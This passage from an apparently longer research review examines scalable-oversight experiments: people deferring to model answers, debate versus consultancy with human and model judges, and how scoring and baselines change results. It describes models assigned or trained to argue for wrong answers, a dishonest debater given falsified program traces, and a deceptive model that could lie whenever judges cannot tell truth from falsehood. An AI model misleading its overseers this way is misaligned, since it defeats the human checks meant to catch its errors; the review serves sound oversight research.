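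The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the study doesn't fully establish it because no randomly assigned group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. The confusing web pages that misled participants might also have misled someone with no prior opinion, just as similar material may have misled GPT-4 during training.

A separate group of ten people worked without any AI answers and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers without the guidance. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people who saw the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Deference would explain the narrower spread among people who saw the answers, since people who copy the same source get similar scores. It may have helped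 weak researchers and held back strong ones, but the group of ten was too small to establish this and wasn't randomly assigned.

The researchers also trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of how the two best performers had done their research, to try to pass on their skill. The model did no better on new questions than when simply asked for the answer.

Hiding the model's answer would not necessarily prevent the bias, because an evaluator may guess it. For example, someone assessing whether a powerful model is safe probably expects it to claim to be safe, and may be inclined to believe that because the model is so competent at everything else. The researchers recommend testing oversight methods on people who start with such a belief, because methods that work on neutral judges may fail on them.

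### Why total accuracy hides deference

In both studies, a person could have scored 75% by never checking anything. Overall accuracy is an average of two very different numbers:

accuracy = m × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − m) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, an overseer who always agrees with it also scores 75% but catches none of its errors. An overseer who keeps 90% of the model's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones scores 75% too. An experimenter who reported only total accuracy would rate the two overseers equally.

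Total accuracy is even less informative when the model is better. If a model is right 95% of the time, a method that catches half its errors adds only 2.5 points. If the method also leads people to reject 3% of the right answers, it loses 2.85 points, and the total falls slightly. Whether the method is still worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might accept rechecking a few correct drug doses to stop half of the dangerous ones.

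Scores for confidence can be misleading in the same way. In the first study, people who had not seen arguments for both sides gave probabilities that were closer to the truth on average. They mostly trusted the model, and it was usually right, so their confidence was usually justified. But they did worse than the other group when the model was wrong.

Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. They need both figures because someone who always contradicted the model on two-option questions would correct all its errors but get every other question wrong. In the first study, the one benefit of showing both arguments was visible only when accuracy was split this way.

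### What other experiments with people and AI show

Bowman and colleagues' result is unusual among experiments in which people work with AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

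The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

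| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel figures are very close to those in the first *Confirmation bias* study, where people alone scored 55%, the model 75% and people with the model 71%. In both cases, people who could barely do the task themselves overruled the AI too often or at the wrong times, while people in the bird task knew enough to correct it.

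This is a problem for sandwiching, which by design puts people in charge of a model that is better at the task than they are. It also helps explain why the 2022 experiment went so well on MMLU, where unaided people and the assistant on its own had been equally accurate, so each could answer many questions correctly that the other got wrong.

The results vary widely around the average, and most of these experiments used older systems that made a prediction and could not discuss it. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among set options. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the overall disadvantage disappears in studies from 2022 and 2023.

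An update on generative AI suggests that newer systems have not solved the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The 0.35 gap comes from only 54 experiments, since few researchers had measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. The agreement with the earlier analysis is still notable, because the two cover almost entirely different studies.

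Neither analysis splits results by whether the AI was right, so neither shows directly how many errors people caught. But improving on unassisted people is the easier test, because people could pass it by copying a competent model.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

How a model presents its help may affect how readily people defer to it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always accept an assistant's answer if it comes with a persuasive explanation, in which case involving a person might achieve nothing.

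*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people checking facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at trusting it when they should if they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This supports the idea that seeing the verdict encourages deference. It also suggests a change to the second *Confirmation bias* study, in which everyone in the main experiment read GPT-4's conclusion before researching.

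Jain and colleagues also got better results than people or AI alone by using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine human and AI ratings. This is a form of know-or-defer in which software, not the person, determines whose judgment to use. It avoids relying on people's unreliable sense of what they know, but it depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. If such a system sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure, nobody will check the mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

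## Does debate succeed only when the judge lacks a text?

In debate, a second model might catch the first one's confident mistakes. Debate has done well in several experiments, but in the best-known ones the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. People who need expert help can often read the text but not understand it, as when a client reads every word of a contract and still doesn't know what it commits them to.

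### What a hidden story provides

Hiding the story reliably keeps the judge from knowing the answers, because the stories are fiction and the judge can't know the answers from elsewhere. Bowman adds that QuALITY's creators checked that people can't answer the questions by skimming or searching for keywords.

A story also contains evidence that is easy to check. Suppose the question is why a pilot turned back, and one debater quotes a line in which the pilot says he is low on fuel. Software confirms that the line is in the story, so the judge doesn't have to trust the debater to know the quote is real. The line could still mislead, for example if the pilot admits on the next page that he lied, but the opponent has also read the story and can quote the admission.

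When the judge lacks a skill, the debaters may have no hidden text to reveal. For example, a judge who can't code might see a ten-line program and have to say which of two numbers it prints. One debater claims that a loop runs four times, and the other claims five. Quoting the loop doesn't help, because the judge can already see every line. The debaters have to explain the program, and the judge has to understand them well enough to notice which explanation is wrong.

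A good debater might narrow the dispute to something the judge can settle, such as whether 5 counts as "less than 5." It is uncertain whether debaters can usually do this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person can easily compare two entries in a schedule but may lack the attention, knowledge or time to check a long proof in one pass. Bowman's slides raise the possibility that even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge.

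### Arguments that added nothing

The first debates about QuALITY stories gave judges some access to the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended.

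The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. They always had access to the story, and on some questions they also saw the passages that both writers had picked, either with or without the arguments. They were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments and least accurate when they had only the story, so the passages helped but adding the arguments did not.

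This may have been because the two writers worked separately, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers add rebuttals. They also replaced the online workers with 16 judges, the more accurate half of a group of 32, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain if they were unsure.

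| Final judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and passages | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, passages, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Judges did slightly worse when they read the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain, and about 13% of answers were then wrong whether or not judges read the arguments. Poor writing in the arguments probably doesn't explain the result, since raters scored their quality above 7 out of 10 on average in a sample of stories.

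### Student debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, up to 250 characters per turn. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters.

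Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have reached about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

Debates also ended sooner than consultancies, after an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. So judges didn't succeed by piecing together more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it. A consultant has no opponent and has to support claims with more quotations.

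The researchers also read the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use the available evidence well. More skillful consultants would probably make the first problem worse, while more skillful honest debaters would reduce the second. But dishonest debaters would improve too, so it isn't certain that debate would keep getting more accurate.

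The ten-point advantage is only moderately strong evidence. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers started collecting consultancies about four months after they started collecting debates, with a somewhat different group of people. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

The same study tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit from debate, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly, and 35% of the quoted text in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one, which left little for an opposing debater to add.

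### Better model debaters

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) did find a benefit with model debaters. The strongest debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Software marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the debaters could write 900 words in total.

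| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

With a model as judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no help and having the story. With human judges, it closed 97% of the gap if people who read the story would score 89%, but 70% if they would score 100%. The 89% figure comes from the benchmark's creators. Khan and colleagues expected readers to score higher on their questions because they had kept only those on which all untimed readers had agreed.

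Khan and colleagues' human judges relied less on an answer key than those in Michael and colleagues' study, who saw the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training. They also chose the 21 judges from 30 candidates by how well the candidates agreed with one another and explained their decisions, which a team could do without knowing any answers.

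The researchers then varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Developers can measure persuasiveness without an answer key by counting how often a judge agrees, but the researchers still needed the key to discover that accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate.

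Using debate as a training reward gives similar results. With the trained models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were nine points more accurate in debate than with a single consultant, on both easier and harder questions.

Khan and colleagues cautioned that their debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story, whereas future models may also reason better. They also thought debate depended on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story would have no way to find out.

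### Why the same stories gave different results

Judges in the two-turn study were right about 75% of the time before they read any arguments. They had five minutes with the story and passages that both sides had picked, so the debate could add only reasoning about evidence they already had. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without help, so debate could improve their scores by supplying evidence as well as reasoning.

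Some of the 28-point gain in the later study may therefore have come from the quotations rather than the arguments. The comparison with consultancy is weak evidence against this, because consultants could quote the story too. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more new text per round than human debaters, yet the judges they advised did worse. But a consultant picks quotations to support only one answer. Separating the two explanations would require showing some judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. That was the most successful condition in the first 2022 study, but neither later study included it in its main comparison.

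The positive results show that debate can get reliable evidence to someone who has no other access to it. This would be useful when a model has read ten thousand pages of company records and its supervisor has read none. The results are less informative about whether arguments help people weigh evidence they can already see, and the 2022 results suggest that arguments may not help.

The later studies also used trained judges and more skillful debaters, which could matter too, and Michael and colleagues analyzed only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. The number of rounds is a less likely explanation, since judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* were as accurate after one turn as after two. The hidden story is still the most obvious difference, but comparing these studies can't prove it was the cause because so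 much else changed.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues could make a fairer comparison because they used weaker models to judge many kinds of task within one study. Some were reading tasks in which the judge could not see the text. In others, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, the judge and the debaters saw the same material.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, so that advantage doesn't depend on the judge lacking information. Debate's advantage over a judge who answers alone does depend on it, since debate did better on reading tasks with a hidden text but had mixed results when nothing was hidden.

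When deciding whether to use debate, comparing it with an unaided judge matters more than comparing it with consultancy, because the first comparison shows whether debate helps the judge at all. Consultancy with assigned sides is also a fairly easy baseline to beat.

The judge's own ability explains part of the difference. Suppose a judge who relied entirely on a debate would be right 75% of the time on any task. If the story is hidden and the judge can only guess between two answers, debate adds 25 percentage points. If the judge can already solve 75% of the problems in a mathematics task alone, debate adds nothing, even though it is just as informative. Hiding the text guarantees that the judge has a lot of room to improve.

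This can't be the whole explanation, because a judge who combined good arguments with their own knowledge should do better than with either alone. In a few cases Kenton and colleagues' judges did worse after a debate, mainly when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The researchers suggested that models trained to answer questions directly may be unused to judging debates. If so, debate might still help human judges in those cases.

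### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to test this with a true skill gap, using judges who had never programmed. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. The researchers tried both debate and consultancy. The judges could search the web, though on average they visited fewer than one site per session.

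The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo argued about fairly easy programs and couldn't make a convincing case for the wrong output. The second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying. The team removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a falsified record of the program's steps to argue from. The models still made obvious mistakes, and the side defending the right output also made too many.

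The team then dropped the project. The researcher who described it did not consider it a negative result for debate, because judges had done so well in consultancy that the experiment never created the danger debate is supposed to reduce.

A valid test of debate therefore needs a model that can mislead the judge, and consultancy is a simple way to check for this. If judges usually see through a lone consultant who defends a wrong answer, the experiment can't show how much an opponent would help. By this standard, Michael and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 was also a weak test, since GPT-4 fooled judges only 13% of the time.

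This requirement is awkward because developers train their models to be honest and helpful. Researchers may need a version without that training, which AI companies sometimes have, or they may have to train a model to argue for wrong answers. The honest side also has to be competent, because judges learn little from a debate in which both sides misread the program.

### People judging unfamiliar science

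Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without hiding a text. They wanted questions with definite answers, on which people would have opinions but few would have firm knowledge. They picked ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each.

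In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and given up because they weren't viable. Someone who believes nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably find the false statement more plausible.

The researchers used this connection to control for what people already believed. They first asked each participant about the general topic and made sure roughly half of each group started with the correct view. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Comparing the two choices separates what people learned from what they already knew. Each participant read only one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

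Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages show how many people changed their minds in each direction:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
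| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of the wrong answers, but people gave up right answers just as readily, as one would expect if they mostly went along with whatever the consultant said. Their confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy did not improve. The consultants could clearly mislead people, so this experiment passes the check that the code pilots failed.

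The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, which is below chance, so a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. But guessing would also have lost them about half of their right answers, and they lost only 11%. The debates therefore probably did help people recognize the truth.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the standard error of that difference is nearly eight points. Among people who started with the wrong general view, accuracy rose substantially, from 20% to 44%, but remained below chance.

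In the debate about supersonic flight, one side could mention that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other side had to argue that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't really exist. The judge had no verified quotations but might have recognized the name, since many people have heard of Concorde. Debate may work without a hidden text when the honest side can remind the judge of something familiar, which would be harder if nothing about the subject were familiar to the judge.

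The researchers also required the debaters to defend the general view behind their statement, so the dishonest side had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A dishonest model free to choose its own strategy might have avoided a position so hard to defend.

### Does the lesson carry over?

A separate group of 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. Someone who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners existed, for example, should be able to use that fact to answer a related question. The group's accuracy was 50.6% on a question before the debate and 58.4% on a different question afterward.

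Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because the 58.4% accuracy is close to the 57.6% among people who answered about the statement they had seen debated. But the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the plausible difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and very little. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so their difficulty could explain part of the change.

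Combining judges' votes helped more. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after a debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

### The same debates with model judges

Model judges read debates about the same statements, with very different results:

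| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title is a little too broad, since one of the weaker models did correct its judgments.

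The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points. But a high starting score doesn't explain why a judge would get worse. Gemma had plenty of room to improve and fell to about chance, perhaps because it couldn't evaluate the arguments of a much stronger model.

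To make the comparison more even, the researchers instructed some models to hold the wrong general view. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave strong enough reasons to change. A model that kept the assigned view might have been unconvinced, or might just have been playing its part.

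Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is moderate. Their human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they presumably had the largest gap and still benefited. People and models differ in more than ability, so a method that fails with a model judge may still work with a person. The reverse is also possible, which is a problem for researchers who use model judges to choose which methods to test on people.

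### What the kind of task can explain

Carro and colleagues' result suggests that debate can help people even when the experimenter hasn't hidden a text. They also describe a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, in which people judged debates about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate helped there too, but less, possibly because people were more often right to begin with.

In both studies, people mainly lacked facts, and a debater can supply a fact in one sentence. Law and medicine often require a judge to apply several rules correctly, which is closer to a skill gap. The first study in *Confirmation bias* used such questions and found no reliable benefit from showing people an argument for each answer. But the two arguments didn't respond to each other, so the study tested only part of what debate offers. There is therefore still little evidence that debate helps people who lack skills rather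 than facts.

The presence of a hidden text predicts fairly well whether debate will beat an unaided judge. But it can't explain why people judging GPT-4's debates were right 78% of the time, while those judging GPT-4-Turbo's debates about similar stories were right 88% of the time. Consultancy accuracy was almost the same in the two studies, at 80% and 78%, so better debating is the most likely reason for the difference. The kind of task also can't explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't when they judged the same claims.

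Whether the debaters have an advantage over the judge may matter more than where it comes from. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters who have a story the judge can't read are guaranteed that advantage. On a coding problem they may not have it. In the non-programmer pilots, for example, both sides misread the harder programs.

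Today's models are much better programmers than those in the pilots, so researchers could now repeat that experiment with debaters who understand the code. They would first need to confirm that a lone consultant can persuade non-programmers of the wrong answer. A comparison group of judges should see the lines and program steps that both sides consider decisive, but not the arguments about them. If judges who saw the full debate still gave more right answers than this group, the arguments would have helped them judge code they could see but not understand.

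## How answer format, baseline and score change which method wins

In the non-programmer pilots, each judge saw two possible outputs and knew that one was right. People who ask a model to write a program don't get such a pair. The researchers could provide one because they had an answer key. With a key, experimenters can also choose how often a model argues for a wrong answer and how to score the judge. Each of these choices can change which oversight method performs best, even with the same models and judges.

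### Two answers on the page

Most debate experiments start from a multiple-choice question and cut it down to two options. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used school mathematics problems that had no wrong options, so they had a model write some. They instructed it to match the format of the correct solution and remove anything that would let a weak model spot the wrong solution without understanding the mathematics.

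A pair helps the judge even if it contains no such clues. Suppose right answers seem more convincing than wrong ones by one standard deviation on average. A judge who sees one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong, and accepts it if it seems convincing enough will be correct about 69% of the time at best. A judge who sees a right and a wrong answer and picks the more convincing one will be correct about 76% of the time. Both judges are equally good at assessing answers, and the second gains seven points from knowing that one of the two is right.

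Debate also benefits because the answer pair guarantees that one debater defends the correct answer. Without an answer key, the models have to supply the answers. If two models each solve 60% of the problems and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 48% of the problems. Both are right on 36%, which leaves nothing to debate, and both are wrong on 16%, where the judge can only choose between two errors. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so exactly one debater would be right less often.

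### A model that proposes its own answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, uses a single solution instead of a pair of answers. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes the solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. Each argues for its own view, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

A critic who is free to agree gives the judge information that an opponent who must always object can't. Suppose the proposer is right 70% of the time and the critic correctly assesses 85% of right and wrong solutions alike. A solution then has about a 93% chance of being right if the critic agrees and about a 29% chance if the critic objects. With an opponent who must always object, the chance stays at 70% until the judge weighs the content of the objection.

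The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems, scored by hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solution must match a stored grid exactly. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for the verdict "wrong" combines the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that were correct with the share of wrong solutions the judge found. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 score for the verdict "right." A judge who accepts every solution from a proposer who is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of only 47 out of 100.

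| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer solves | Judge solves | Debate's gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

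Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, where judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions, and made no detectable difference in the last two. The paper concludes that debate needs a critic who is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge who checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two. With only five pairings, this explanation is a hypothesis that fits the data, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of these conditions from differences in general ability.

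These results are good evidence that debate can work without a hidden text or a listed pair of answers, but they don't show that the judges added much. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own, and rebuttals after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. A developer who used only the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. That is fine if the critic is honest, and nobody told these critics to mislead, so the open format tests whether a judge can catch a model's mistakes. When experimenters assign the sides, one debater always defends a wrong answer, which tests whether a judge can resist a model that argues for something false.

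An open format also makes the answer key harder to get right. A multiple-choice question needs only one stored letter, but a coding task needs tests that correctly mark any program a model might write. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blame errors in the benchmark, because their AI-assisted review found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. January 1 to 10 should therefore give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so all three were marked wrong. If such errors explain the result, the faulty key made debate look far worse than it was.

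### How often the consultant is wrong

If the consultant is randomly assigned a side to argue, a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. If the consultant chooses its side and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%. A debate method that scores 70% therefore beats consultancy by 20 points in the first case and loses by five in the second.

The ranking can also change when the judge is less gullible. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 30% of the time when the consultant defends the wrong one. This judge scores 60% if the consultant's side is assigned at random and 75% if the consultant is right 75% of the time. Debate, at 70%, again beats consultancy in the first case and loses to it in the second. The two methods tie when the consultant is right two-thirds of the time.

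A higher total can still be a worse result. Imagine 400 questions on which the model would choose the right answer 300 times, and suppose that judges of a debate are right 70% of the time whichever answer the model prefers:

| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's right answers accepted | 270 | 210 |
| Model's right answers rejected | 30 | 90 |
| Model's wrong answers accepted | 70 | 30 |
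| Model's wrong answers rejected | 30 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 300 (75%) | 280 (70%) |

With debate, the judge makes 20 fewer correct decisions but also approves 40 fewer wrong answers. If a developer trains a model on these decisions, each wrong answer the judge approves trains the model to give more wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real data. When they assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on every task. They then simulated open consultancy by keeping only the consultancy sessions in which the assigned answer was the one the model gave when asked directly. They reused the debates, so debate's accuracy should hardly have changed. On reading tasks with a hidden text, where the model's choice was right 88% of the time, open consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate. On tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well with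 both methods, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

Debate still did much better on questions the model got wrong. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so most of their accuracy came from the model's own accuracy.

The choice of baseline also affects how a result sounds. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges scored 54% with consultancy, which Quanta Magazine describes as the result of "debate-free tests," barely better than a coin flip. But the experimenters had assigned the side each consultant argued, so the figure is a poor guide to how judges would do with a single model trying to answer correctly.

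### What an opponent adds

A consultant gives the judge only one side of the case, so debate might win simply because it presents both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests this with two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

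| Method | Judge accuracy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for the other answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | A direct comparison |
| Debate | 77% | Debaters who can answer each other |

Seven points of debate's nine-point lead come from letting the judge hear and compare both sides. At most two come from the debaters' replies, which were supposed to be debate's main advantage, and even those two may reflect better training instead. The researchers had trained the consultants to persuade a judge who heard no one else, and the fully trained consultant mostly repeated itself, with 98% of the quoted material in its second speech coming from its first. The debaters had learned to quote more of the story.

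Debate training produced better arguments, which still counts in debate's favor. Judges' accuracy rose four points as the debaters trained but did not rise as the consultants trained. A comparison of finished transcripts doesn't show this benefit, which would matter to a developer who planned to use debate for training.

Double consultancy worked here because the question listed two answers and each consultant defended a different one, so the two had to disagree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses the same name for a setup in which two consultants each write and defend their own solution. Both may propose the same wrong program, and neither has a reason to criticize it. On programming problems, adding this second consultant made no clear difference in one pairing and lowered macro-F1 by almost six points in another.

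The same paper shows how much a baseline depends on seemingly minor details. The researchers kept the debates and consultancies from the first Qwen pairing and changed only the judge. They tried a larger judge model and a simpler prompt that dropped the original instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example independently.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Debate's lead |
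|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

With the simpler prompt, debate's score hardly changed, but its lead shrank because consultancy improved. The remaining lead is not statistically significant. The smaller judge had apparently taken the instruction to be skeptical too far and rejected correct programs. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, however, so it isn't better for every judge. A researcher who tried only one prompt could report a lead for debate of either 14 points or seven with the same models.

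### Why researchers assign wrong answers

Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy* proposed open consultancy as a replacement for the assigned version. Developers would train a model to choose an answer and defend it as convincingly as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model with bad intentions would get the most reward by telling the truth, so developers could use the answer it picks.

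Roger argued that open consultancy, with training, could sometimes beat debate. As an invented example, suppose judges are so erratic that the truth wins only 55% of debates, and the model can't predict which ones. A model trained on many such outcomes would learn that the true answer is more likely to win and choose it every time, so its answers would be right far more often than the judges' verdicts. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with training, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy experiments didn't test this prediction, because the researchers didn't train the model to persuade anyone.

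One commenter rejected the assumption that the truth is easier to defend when a non-expert hears only one side. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, and only comparing the two would expose the false one. If lies are as convincing as the truth, a deceptive model that chooses its own side can lie every time, whereas a model with an assigned side defends the truth half the time. Roger had already argued that nobody should consult the model on such questions, since a coin flip would do equally well. That is correct, but a non-expert may not know which questions those are.

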